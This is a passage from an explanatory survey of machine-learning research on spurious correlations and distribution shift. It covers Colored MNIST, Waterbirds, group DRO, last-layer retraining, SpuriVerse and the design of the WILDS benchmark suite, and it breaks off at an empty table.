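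Bae, Choi and Lee (2021), in *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization*, also found that IRMv1 generalises much worse when each environment has few examples. They cite a theoretical result that IRMv1 can fail when there are more spurious cues than training environments. Colored MNIST has one cue and two environments, so it does not test this case.

The theory in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* compares how many examples each method needs. Suppose the method chooses from $|\mathcal{H}|$ candidate models, the loss is at most $L$, and the aim is to be within $\nu$ of the lowest possible loss with probability at least $1-\delta$. Under covariate shift, the following number of examples is enough for ERM:

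$$\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log\frac{2|\mathcal{H}|}{\delta}$$

For IRM, the formula has a 4 in place of the 2 when $|\mathcal{H}|$ is large, a difference of $\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\log 2$ that does not grow with the number of models. With a confounder or an effect of the label, ERM converges to the wrong predictor however much data it has. IRM gets within $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ of the right one with a number of examples that grows as $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the amount by which a model may violate the constraint. These results cover linear and polynomial models, and the polynomial case needs a number of environments that grows as a power of the input's dimension. The experiments agree with the theory but fall outside its assumptions, because they used neural networks and two environments.

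One detail of the set-up favours IRM. The penalty weight was chosen by its score on held-out training images. This method favours models that use colour, so it could have selected a weak penalty, but the only candidates were 10,000, 33,000, 66,000 and 100,000. These are all far above 19, roughly the weight at which the digit predictor starts to beat the colour predictor in the original dataset.

### DomainBed and the choice of settings

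Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, removed that kind of advantage by building DomainBed, software that runs many domain-generalisation methods under the same conditions. Its first release had nine methods and seven image datasets, including Colored MNIST with its 90%, 80% and 10% domains. Each domain in turn serves as the test domain while the methods train on the other two. For each method and test domain, DomainBed tries 20 random combinations of settings, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated the whole study three times.

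They compared three ways of choosing among the 20 resulting models:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains.
- **Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation** trains without one of the training domains, scores the model on that domain, repeats this for each training domain and picks the settings with the best average.
- **Test-domain validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this an oracle and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

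| Basis for choosing settings | ERM, 10% domain | IRM, 10% domain | ERM, average of three domains | IRM, average of three domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Test-domain validation | 30.0% | 65.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

The 10% domain is the test environment of the original experiment. IRM scored 10.1% or 65.2% there, depending only on how the settings were chosen. With training-domain validation, all nine methods scored between 10.0% and 10.5%. This selection method would reject any of the 20 IRM models that had learned to ignore colour, because colour predicts the labels of the validation images better than the digit does. Validating on a held-out training domain doesn't help, because colour still matches the label for 80% or 90% of its images.

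The three-domain average is hard to interpret because it combines very different results. ERM averaged 52%, which is close to chance, but its accuracy was about 73% on each of the 90% and 80% domains and 10% on the third. When ERM is tested on the 80% domain, it trains on the 90% and 10% domains, so colour matches the label in half of the training images overall and is useless as a cue. When it is tested on the 90% domain, colour matches the label in 45% of the training images. ERM therefore learns the digit in both cases, and only the 10% domain tests whether a method can avoid relying on colour.

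Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation also lowers the scores on the two easy domains, to about 46% for ERM. When either of these is the test domain, one of the two training domains is the 10% domain. A network trained only on the other training domain learns colour and does very badly on the 10% domain, and a network trained only on the 10% domain does very badly on the other. A network that has learned nothing scores 50% on both, so the procedure probably selects settings under which the network barely learns.

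The scores of 30.0% and 65.2% in the last row of the first pair of table columns show that the 20 candidates can include good models, but not that anyone could find them without labelled images from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They also allow only one evaluation on test data per combination of settings, with no early stopping.

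The original experiment seems to have used test data in a similar way. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. For IRM, they tried random settings, in which the penalty weight started at 1 and, after 50 to 250 steps, rose to a random value between 100 and 1,000,000. They then kept the network whose lowest accuracy across the training and test environments was highest. Choosing the network this way would explain why IRM's original 66.9% is close to DomainBed's 65.2% and far from its 10.1%. If the paper's account is right, the published settings that Creager and colleagues reused already contained information from the test environment.

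The arbitrary settings probably also made ERM look worse. IRM originally led ERM by about 50 points, but the gap was about 35 in DomainBed when both methods could use the test domain. This comparison is rough because the networks and training procedures differed, but IRM keeps a large lead when both methods have the same access to the test domain.

Some later methods include their own rule for when to stop training. Bae and colleagues point out that low validation error does not guarantee an invariant predictor, so they stop when the validation losses are nearly equal across the training environments. This requires no test data. A predictor that uses the digit's shape meets this condition, and one that uses its colour does not. A network that always gives the same output would also meet it, so the rule can't work on its own.

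On the other six datasets, the choice of rule mattered much less, and no method beat ERM's average over all seven by more than one point. Colored MNIST is the only one of the seven in which the domain changes the correct relationship between image and label. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* suggests that many of the other datasets resemble the selection version, because people labelled the images by looking at them, and that ERM and IRM should therefore perform about equally well on them.

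Scores from DomainBed and the original set-up are not interchangeable, as *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) notes, because the two use the same dataset with completely different experimental settings. A reported "Colored MNIST accuracy" may be the score on the 10% domain or the average over three domains, under any of the three rules.

### Ten colours for ten digits

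Another version, from *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020), has ten classes and only one training set. The paper assigns each digit from 0 to 9 its own colour, with small random variations. Most training images have their digit's colour, and a small share have one of the other nine. The label is always the true digit. In the test set, every combination of digit and colour is equally common, so a model that used only colour would score 10%.

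*CosFairNet* (2024) uses the same kind of dataset and reports how many of the 55,000 training images are exceptions. The accuracies below are three-run averages from Nam and colleagues.

| Share of exceptions | Exceptions in 55,000 images | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,449 | 77.6% | 85.4% | 84.5% |
| 2% | 986 | 62.3% | 80.5% | 76.3% |
| 1% | 491 | 50.3% | 74.0% | 71.3% |
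| 0.5% | 249 | 35.3% | 63.4% | 59.7% |

The same network scored 96.4% when trained on images with no link between colour and digit. A tenth of the test images have the expected colour, and ordinary training gets almost all of them right, so they contribute about 10 points to each score in that column. On the other images, ordinary training was only 28.2% accurate at a 0.5% share.

Networks rely on colour here for a different reason than in the original dataset, where colour predicted the training labels better than the digit did. In this variant the digit predicts the label of every training image and colour predicts at most 99.5% of them, so a model that used only colour would have a higher training error. Nam and colleagues argue that networks use colour because it is easier to learn. When they trained a network to classify the colour instead, with the digit as the misleading cue, its accuracy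 was 99.97%, compared with 100% after training on data in which colour and digit were not linked. During training on digits, the loss on images with the expected colour quickly fell to nearly zero, while the loss on the exceptions rose at first and fell only later.

Their method, also called Learning from Failure, uses this difference in timing. It trains two networks at once. The first has a loss that gives more weight to images it already classifies confidently, so it concentrates on the easy cue. The second has an ordinary loss but weights each image by

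$$W(x)=\frac{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)}{\text{CE}(f_B(x),y)+\text{CE}(f_D(x),y)}$$

where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $f_B$ the first network and $f_D$ the second. An image that the first network gets wrong has a weight near 1, so the second network learns mainly from the exceptions. The special loss is essential. When the first network had an ordinary loss, it also learned some of the digits' shapes, and the second network's accuracy at a 1% share fell from 74.0% to 49.9%, no better than ordinary training.

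Learning from Failure beat group DRO at every share in the table, even though group DRO needs colour labels for the images and Learning from Failure doesn't. It does assume that the misleading cue is easier to learn and that the training data contain some exceptions to it. The comparison leaves out IRM, which could not run on this dataset without some way of dividing the training images into environments.

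*Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) introduces Multi-Color MNIST, in which the background has two misleading colours that match the digit at different rates. Learning from Failure detected only the colour with the stronger link to the digit. It had been the best method on an earlier dataset, Biased MNIST, whose seven misleading cues all match the label at the same rate of 0.7.

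### Colored MNIST in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Colored MNIST, now usually alongside datasets of photographs. In *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Kim, Jo and colleagues (2026) evaluate their method on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA as examples of spurious correlation. In unsupervised domain adaptation, a method trains on labelled images from the training domains and unlabelled images from the test domain. Their method assumes that the link between image and label in the test domain is a mixture of the links in the training domains, and minimises the loss for the worst plausible mixture.

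The original two-colour design would violate this assumption. The share of red 3s with label 1 is far lower at test than in either training environment, so no mixture of the two environments can match it.

Unlabelled test images in that design can also reveal how colour relates to the label at test. If colour matches the label for a share $m$ of the images, and the digit matches it for 75%, then colour and digit indicate the same label for a share $0.25+0.5m$. This is 67.5% in the pooled training data and 30% at test. A method given the 75% figure could use the unlabelled images to infer that $m$ is 0.1 at test, reverse the colour rule and score 90%. Methods such as IRM are trained without these images, so their scores are not comparable with those of methods that use them.

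## Waterbirds and the reliance on image backgrounds

Waterbirds applies the idea behind Colored MNIST to photographs. Sagawa and colleagues built it to test group DRO in a 2019 paper. The classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. As in the selection version of Colored MNIST, the label always matches the bird, so a classifier that recognised every bird would score 100% in every group.

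### Building the dataset

The birds come from CUB, a set of photographs that records each bird's species and outline. The backgrounds come from Places, a collection of scenes. Sagawa and colleagues combined them in four steps:

1. They labelled seabirds, such as gulls and pelicans, and waterfowl, such as mallards and grebes, as waterbirds. All other species became landbirds.
2. They cut out each bird along its outline.
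3. They pasted 95% of the waterbirds in the training set onto an ocean or a lake, and the other 5% onto a bamboo or broadleaf forest.
4. They did the reverse for landbirds, with 95% on land and 5% on water.

| Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% |

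As with the cows and camels, a rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups.

In the validation and test sets, half the birds of each type appear on land and half on water, because the rare groups would otherwise have too few images for a reliable score. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by its share of the training set, so that the average reflects the training distribution. Waterbirds on land therefore count for 1.2% of the average.

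A ResNet-50, a standard image network, was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and then trained on Waterbirds with ERM. After 300 passes through the data, it classified every training image correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. When training stopped after one pass, before the network could memorise the exceptions, worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%, close to the 0% that a classifier would get if it used only the background.

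### Group DRO

With $m$ groups and $L_g(\theta)$ as the average training loss in group $g$, group DRO's aim of minimising the largest group loss has two equivalent forms:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)\;=\;\min_\theta\ \max_{q\in\Delta_m}\ \sum_{g=1}^{m}q_g\,L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta_m$ is the set of non-negative group weights that sum to 1. The forms are equal because the maximum over $q$ is reached when all the weight is on the worst group.

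*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, first describes a simplified version that finds the worst group at each step and trains only on that group. Sagawa and colleagues change the weights gradually instead, which makes training more stable. They repeat three steps, which *CTC-DRO* (2025) sets out for small batches of examples:

1. Compute the average loss $\bar\ell_g$ of each group in the batch.
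2. Multiply each group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q\bar\ell_g)$, where $\eta_q$ is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum:

$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\exp(\eta_q\bar\ell_g)}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\exp(\eta_q\bar\ell_{g'})}$$

3. Adjust the network to reduce the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g\bar\ell_g$.

Suppose all four groups start with a weight of 25%, the step size is 0.1, and the losses are 2.0 for waterbirds on land, 1.0 for landbirds on water, 0.2 for waterbirds on water and 0.05 for landbirds on land. After one update, the weight of waterbirds on land rises to 28%. After ten updates with the same losses, it would be 60%, and the weight of landbirds on land would be 8%. In real training, a group's loss tends to fall as its weight rises, and the weights then shift towards other groups.

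Sagawa and colleagues prove that the method converges when the loss is convex, but the proof does not cover neural networks. Training with the method takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. Researchers have since applied the method to online comments and satellite images.

| Waterbirds training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
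| Standard | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

As on CelebA, group DRO works best when the network cannot fit every training image. Even then, with the strong penalty, accuracy on the smallest group fell 15.4 points from training to test, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. To correct for this, Sagawa and colleagues add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant. At $C=2$, which gave the best validation result, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

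### Balancing the groups

A simpler remedy is to draw training images from each of the four groups with equal probability. When Sagawa and colleagues tried this in a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO and 63.7% for ERM. They also show that for convex losses, some fixed weighting always gives the same solution as group DRO, but for other losses there may be no such weighting. In one case they construct with two examples, the best model has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every weighting leads to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0.

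Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, tested two forms of balancing. Reweighting changes how often the training algorithm draws each image, so each waterbird on land appears about 62 times as often as each landbird on land. Subsampling discards images until every combination of bird and background has as many images as the smallest one, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images. They also tested balancing only the two kinds of bird, which needs no background labels.

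| Method | Needs background labels for training images | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% |
| Class reweighting | No | 86.1% |
| Class subsampling | No | 82.4% |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 87.6% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 89.1% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% |

Group subsampling had the highest score although it used less than 5% of the images. The differences among the three methods that use background labels are not statistically significant, however. Group subsampling was also about seven times as fast as group DRO across the four datasets in the study. Reweighting keeps all the data but needs careful early stopping. In a simulated example, its worst-group accuracy declined as training continued, because the model could use random noise to memorise the rare examples.

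On MultiNLI, group DRO did beat the other methods by 8.4 points, so a ranking on Waterbirds need not hold elsewhere.

ERM's 85.5% in the table is 25 points above the score Sagawa and colleagues got with standard training. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size for each method, and kept the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. This requires background labels for the validation images, even when training needs none. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy across the four datasets fell by 15.6 points for ERM, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for group subsampling. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

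Models are unusually easy to tune on Waterbirds because its designers balanced the backgrounds in the validation set. Sagawa and colleagues warn that tuning would be harder and noisier if the validation data were as skewed as the training data.

### Retraining only the last layer

An image network such as ResNet-50 has two parts. Most of its layers turn the picture into a list of numbers, its features, and a final layer adds up those features with different weights to produce a score for each label. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, leave the first part unchanged and replace the second. They call the method Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR):

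1. Train the whole network with ERM on the full, unbalanced training set.
2. Discard the final layer.
3. Take all images of the smallest group in the validation set, and an equal number from each of the other groups.
4. Fit a new final layer to the features of these images by logistic regression, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the last two steps ten times with different random selections, and average the resulting weights.

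Retraining only the final layer of the ERM model raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% and lowered average accuracy from 98.1% to 94.2%. Because a final layer can only combine information that the features already contain, the original features must have described the bird well enough to classify it. The ERM model failed on the rare groups because its final layer gave too much weight to the background.

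Kirichenko and colleagues also trained ERM networks on versions of Waterbirds with different links between bird and background, then tested them on images whose backgrounds had been replaced with plain grey.

| Training images with a matching background | Worst-group accuracy, normal test images | Worst-group accuracy, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
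| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds could tell waterbirds from landbirds when the background was removed. Its score for an ordinary image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, so a strong background signal could outweigh a correct bird signal.

The balanced data is one advantage that makes the 92.9% easier to reach. The validation set has about 1,200 images, and if its mix of birds is the same as in training, about 140 of them show waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set. In *Out of Spuriousity*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024) retrained the last layer on images balanced without group labels, and worst-group accuracy was 75.5%, hardly better than the 74.9% of ERM.

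The other advantage is the earlier training on ImageNet, which may have supplied much of the network's knowledge of birds. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trained a smaller network from random weights. Last-layer retraining then raised accuracy on rare groups only from 67.4% to 73.3%, while group DRO reached 76.7%. They attribute part of the limit to a step that averages each feature over the whole image, which can mix bird and background in one number. The new final layer then cannot remove the background signal without losing some of the bird signal.

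ImageNet weights are not always essential. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks from scratch on images that join an easy, misleading picture to a harder one that determines the label. When the easy picture matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new final layer recovered the harder cue almost perfectly. When it always matched, a new final layer still did so for two of the three pairings, although the original networks had scored 0% on the worst group. It failed for the third, which joined an easy digit to a harder photograph of a car or truck.

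### The Backgrounds Challenge

Waterbirds has a deliberately strong link between bird and background. To measure how much ordinary classifiers depend on backgrounds, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built the Backgrounds Challenge from ImageNet photographs. They grouped ImageNet categories into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird, vehicle and insect, and made several altered versions of the test images. The bird class alone covers 52 ImageNet categories, which suggests that ImageNet training teaches a network a good deal about birds before it is trained on Waterbirds.

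The main measurement, the background gap, is the difference in accuracy between two versions of the images. In Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another image of its own class. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class, so it gives no information about the label. Both versions have the same traces of cutting and pasting, such as rough edges, so the gap mostly reflects the background itself.

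| ResNet-50 training data | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
| Only the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The study's networks had gaps of 6 to 14 points after training on ImageNet and 13 to 22 points after training on the nine classes alone. Neither the amount of data nor the finer categories of ImageNet explained the difference. More accurate networks tended to have smaller gaps, even though they were better at guessing the class from the background alone.

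Networks trained only on backgrounds identified the class of 40–50% of test images, compared with 11% for guessing. For about 35% of images, an ordinary network classified the original correctly but failed when the background came from a random class. This figure probably overstates the need for backgrounds, because cutting and pasting alone also lowers accuracy, as the Mixed-Same column shows.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading background for each object. For 87.5% of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, not an ordinary error rate, but some backgrounds misled the network on many objects. The most effective insect background made it classify 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

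Training on Mixed-Rand images raised accuracy on Mixed-Rand by 17.3 points but lowered accuracy on the original photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues later got a similar benefit by retraining only the last layer on such images.

### Recent results on Waterbirds

Much recent work tries to avoid group labels. In August 2026, Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposed a way to find the rare images after ordinary training has finished. The idea is that a network classifies most images by a simple shared rule, which survives a loss of detail, but memorises the exceptions by details specific to each one. The method has four steps:

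1. Train a network with ERM until it fits the training images.
2. Blur every training image and check whether the predicted label changes.
3. Divide each kind of bird into images whose prediction changed and images whose prediction did not, which gives four approximate groups.
4. Train a new network from the same ImageNet weights, drawing equally often from each approximate group.

| Group | Prediction changed by blurring | ERM | Kumar's groups | True groups |
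|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 7.3% | 99.7% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Landbird on water | 70.7% | 77.8% | 81.0% | 89.7% |
| Waterbird on land | 69.6% | 57.3% | 80.8% | 85.8% |
| Waterbird on water | 3.5% | 93.6% | 93.5% | 91.9% |
| All test images | | 85.8% | 88.9% | 92.3% |

Without group labels, the method raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, about four fifths of the gain achieved with labels, which brought it to 85.8%. It did so although 293 of the 462 images it singled out came from the large groups. Kumar argues that showing the network a few ordinary images more often does little harm. The evidence is one training run per method on one dataset, with a single blur strength.

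The last row also shows how much the choice of average matters. Kumar reports plain accuracy on the balanced test images, which is 85.8% for ERM. With the group weights that Sagawa and colleagues use, the same network would score 97.0%.

Le and colleagues also avoid group labels. They cluster the images by their features, then remove about half of the network's connections in a way that breaks up clusters that seem to reflect a shared background. Their worst-group accuracy was 82.5%. A comparison in *SAGE* (2026) lists 88.7% for DISC, another method without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses the labels and reached 91.2% by penalising the network when its final layer responds to the differences between backgrounds. Last-layer retraining, a method from 2022, still scores higher than all of these,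 at 92.9%.

Small leads mean little, however, because the same method gets very different scores in different papers.

| Source of the worst-group score | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, after a search over settings | 63.7% | 91.4% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% |
| Le and colleagues | 74.9% | 87.0% |
| Park and colleagues, citing *Change is Hard* | 69.1% | 78.6% |
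| Chew and Wang, without ImageNet weights | 67.4% | 76.7% |

Group DRO's lead over ERM ranges from under 2 points to almost 28. Kumar's 80.8% is well above an ERM score of 57.3%, but below the 85.5% that Idrissi and colleagues got by tuning ERM with group-labelled validation data.

Group proportions do not fully explain worst-group accuracy either. *Mind the Tail* (2026) studies how to choose a small training set. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and selection with better group proportions gave 63.7%. With those same proportions, choosing easy examples gave 64.0% and choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) removes the two rare groups from training. Most existing methods then do worse because they rely on at least a few examples from those groups. The one that held up creates such examples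 itself, using pixel-level outlines of the birds.

### SpuriVerse: misleading cues in ordinary photographs

Large vision-language models answer questions about images in words, and they learn from web-scale data that nobody has labelled with backgrounds or groups. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, therefore looked for misleading cues by working backwards from a model's mistakes:

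1. They ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing tests, and collected its 11,225 errors.
2. GPT-4o attributed 1,717 of these errors to a misleading cue, and human reviewers agreed in 194 cases.
3. For each case, GPT-4o wrote two descriptions of a scene with the same correct answer, one with the cue and one without it. An umbrella, for example, may lead a model to answer "rainy" although the picture shows sunshine.
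4. An image generator made ten pictures from each description, and people checked them.
5. Yang and colleagues kept a case if at least one of three models was 30 or more percentage points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

This left 124 kinds of misleading cue, each with the original photograph and ten generated pictures that contain the cue, for 1,364 questions. With ten pictures with the cue and ten without, a 30-point difference is only three pictures. A model that was right half the time regardless of the cue would show such a difference in about 13% of cases, so some of the 124 may have passed by chance.

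They tested 15 models, including the following. Random guessing would score 40.7%.

| Model | Original photographs with the cue | Generated pictures with the cue | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3% | 47.0% | 82.7% |
| o3 | 29.0% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20.2% | 34.6% | 80.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4% | 37.4% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 37.9% | 42.6% | 73.1% |

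All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original photographs, so the cues drew them towards particular wrong answers. GPT-4o's score of 15.3% is weak evidence, because the test consists of questions it had already got wrong. The other models' scores are better evidence that different models share these weaknesses. These scores are for models from 2025 or earlier, not current ones.

The ordinary questions are a random sample from the source tests, not the same scenes without the cue. The gap of 30 to 67 points therefore combines the effect of the cue with anything else that makes the selected questions harder. The paired pictures from step 4 would give a cleaner comparison, but Yang and colleagues used them to select the cases.

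Warning the models about misleading cues helped somewhat. When the prompt asked GPT-4o to describe possible cues and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original photographs rose from 16.1% to 41.9%. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on some kinds of cue and tested them on others.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Original photographs with new cues | Ordinary questions |
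|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | None | 41.6% | 73.4% |
| | Generated pictures with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% |
| | Equal mix with ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | None | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| | Generated pictures with cues | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| | Equal mix with ordinary questions | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Fine-tuning on the generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on unfamiliar cues but lowered it by 14 to 17 points on ordinary questions. Mixing ordinary questions into the training data about halved this drop and kept most of the gain. Each test contained only about 25 original photographs, so the scores are imprecise.

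Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that they lost accuracy elsewhere because they normally rely on shortcuts. The models could instead have improved by learning to reject the obvious answer, which is wrong in every fine-tuning picture with a cue. Doing so would also reduce their accuracy on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right.

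## How the WILDS suite was built and how it measures a drop in performance

Researchers created the shifts in Colored MNIST and Waterbirds artificially, by colouring digits and pasting birds onto new scenes. Koh and colleagues consider such datasets useful for controlled experiments because each one isolates a single change. But robustness to one kind of change does not necessarily carry over to another. In earlier studies that they cite, some models coped with artificially corrupted images but not with photographs from a new dataset, and one method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset consistently reduced it on satellite images. They therefore assembled WILDS from data that specialists had collected for practical purposes, and split it by differences that matter in practice, such as which hospital the data came from.

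### The ten datasets

| Dataset | Task | Domain | Type of shift | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name the animal in a camera-trap photograph | Camera | Domain generalisation | Macro F1 |
| Camelyon17 | Detect tumour tissue in part of a slide | Hospital | Domain generalisation | Average accuracy |
| RxRx1 | Identify the genetic treatment that cells received | Batch of experiments | Domain generalisation | Average accuracy |
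| OGB-MolPCBA | Predict a molecule's results in 128 laboratory tests | Group of similar molecules | Domain generalisation | Average precision |
| GlobalWheat | Locate wheat heads in photographs of fields | Imaging session | Domain generalisation | Accuracy averaged over sessions |
| CivilComments | Decide whether an online comment is toxic | Identity mentioned | Subpopulation shift | Worst-group accuracy |
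| FMoW | Classify land use in a satellite image | Year and region | Both | Worst-region accuracy |
| PovertyMap | Estimate an area's wealth from a satellite image | Country, and urban or rural | Both | Lower of the urban and rural correlations |
| Amazon | Predict the star rating of a product review | Reviewer | Both | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile |
| Py150 | Predict the next piece of Python code | Code repository | Both | Accuracy on class and method names |

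The scores reflect what users of each model would need. For each species in iWildCam, F1 combines the share of the model's identifications that are right with the share of the species' photographs that the model finds. Macro F1 averages this over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Average accuracy would suit conservationists badly, because about a third of the photographs show no animal.

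Koh and colleagues consulted specialists in each field and chose datasets by three criteria:

1. Standard training must perform much worse under the shift.
2. The task, the score and the split between training and test data must resemble real use. Training a pedestrian detector only on daytime photographs and testing it at night would fail this criterion, because any sensible training set would include both.
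3. The training data must give a method something to learn robustness from. Every dataset therefore has several training domains and records which example came from which.

The third criterion allows the number of training domains to vary widely. The training set covers three hospitals in Camelyon17, 33 batches in RxRx1, 243 cameras in iWildCam and over 40,000 groups of molecules in OGB-MolPCBA.

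### Harmful shift or harder test?

The first criterion needs a way to measure the drop. The simplest is to test one model on new examples from its training domains and on examples from the test domains, then subtract, as Beery and colleagues did with their camera traps. But the test domains may just be harder. Let $A(S\to T)$ be the accuracy on $T$ of a model trained on $S$. The simple difference then has two parts:

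$$A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})=\underbrace{A(\text{train}\to\text{train})-A(\text{test}\to\text{test})}_{\text{difference in difficulty}}+\underbrace{A(\text{test}\to\text{test})-A(\text{train}\to\text{test})}_{\text{cost of the shift}}$$

In the second part, the test data stay the same and only the training data change. Koh and colleagues want to measure this part, but doing so requires a large labelled training set from the test domains, which they rarely had. They describe five ways to obtain an in-distribution (ID) score for comparison.

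| ID comparison | Training data | Test data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test-to-test | Test domains | Test domains | Needs many labelled examples from the test domains |
| Mixed-to-test | Training and test domains | Test domains | One model has to fit both, which may lower its score |
| Train-to-train | Training domains | Training domains | The ID and OOD test sets may differ in difficulty |
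| Average | Training domains | All groups together, compared with the worst group | Some groups may be harder than others |
| Random split | All domains, shuffled | All domains, shuffled | The test set differs from the official one |

None of the ten datasets uses the test-to-test comparison. Koh and colleagues use mixed-to-test where they can.

GlobalWheat shows how much the choice matters. It has 6,515 photographs from 47 imaging sessions in 12 countries. The model must draw a box around each wheat head, the top of the plant that holds the grain. A predicted box is correct if the area it shares with a true box is at least half the area that the two cover together. The accuracy on one image is

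$$\frac{TP}{TP+FN+FP}$$

where $TP$ is the number of wheat heads found, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of false boxes. The training images come from Europe and the test images from Australia and North America.

An ERM model scored 77.1% on new European images and 51.2% on the test images. Wheat heads are harder to tell apart where they grow densely, so the test fields might be difficult for any model. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving half of each test session's images into the training set, removing an equal number of European images, and testing on the other half. The model trained on this mix scored 63.3%, and the original model scored 49.6% on the same images. If 63.3% is used as an estimate of $A(\text{test}\to\text{test})$, then 13.8 points of the fall from 77.1% to 49.6% come from the extra difficulty of the test images and 13.7 points come from the shift.

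The split is approximate. The mixed model also had to learn European fields, which may have lowered its score. But it trained on photographs from the same sessions as the test images, and these match the test images more closely than photographs from another local field would.

The average also hides large differences between sessions, as these three examples show.

| Test session | Mixed model | European model | Gap |
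|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatoon, Canada | 78.3% | 77.1% | 1.2 points |
| Manhattan, Kansas | 73.3% | 48.9% | 24.4 points |
| Maricopa, Arizona | 34.7% | 16.0% | 18.7 points |

The Canadian images were easy for both models. The Kansas images were easy only for a model with local training data, and the Arizona images were hard even with such data, partly because leaves hid some of the wheat heads.

A train-to-train comparison can also understate the drop in performance. On RxRx1, ERM scored 35.9% on new images from the training batches and 29.9% on the test batches, a gap of 6 points. The mixed-to-test score was 39.8%, which is 9.9 points above the score on the test batches. The ID test set was a little harder than the OOD test set because it contained a slightly larger share of a cell type on which the model did poorly.

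For the other datasets, Koh and colleagues used whichever comparison was practical.

| Dataset | ID comparison | ID score | OOD score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
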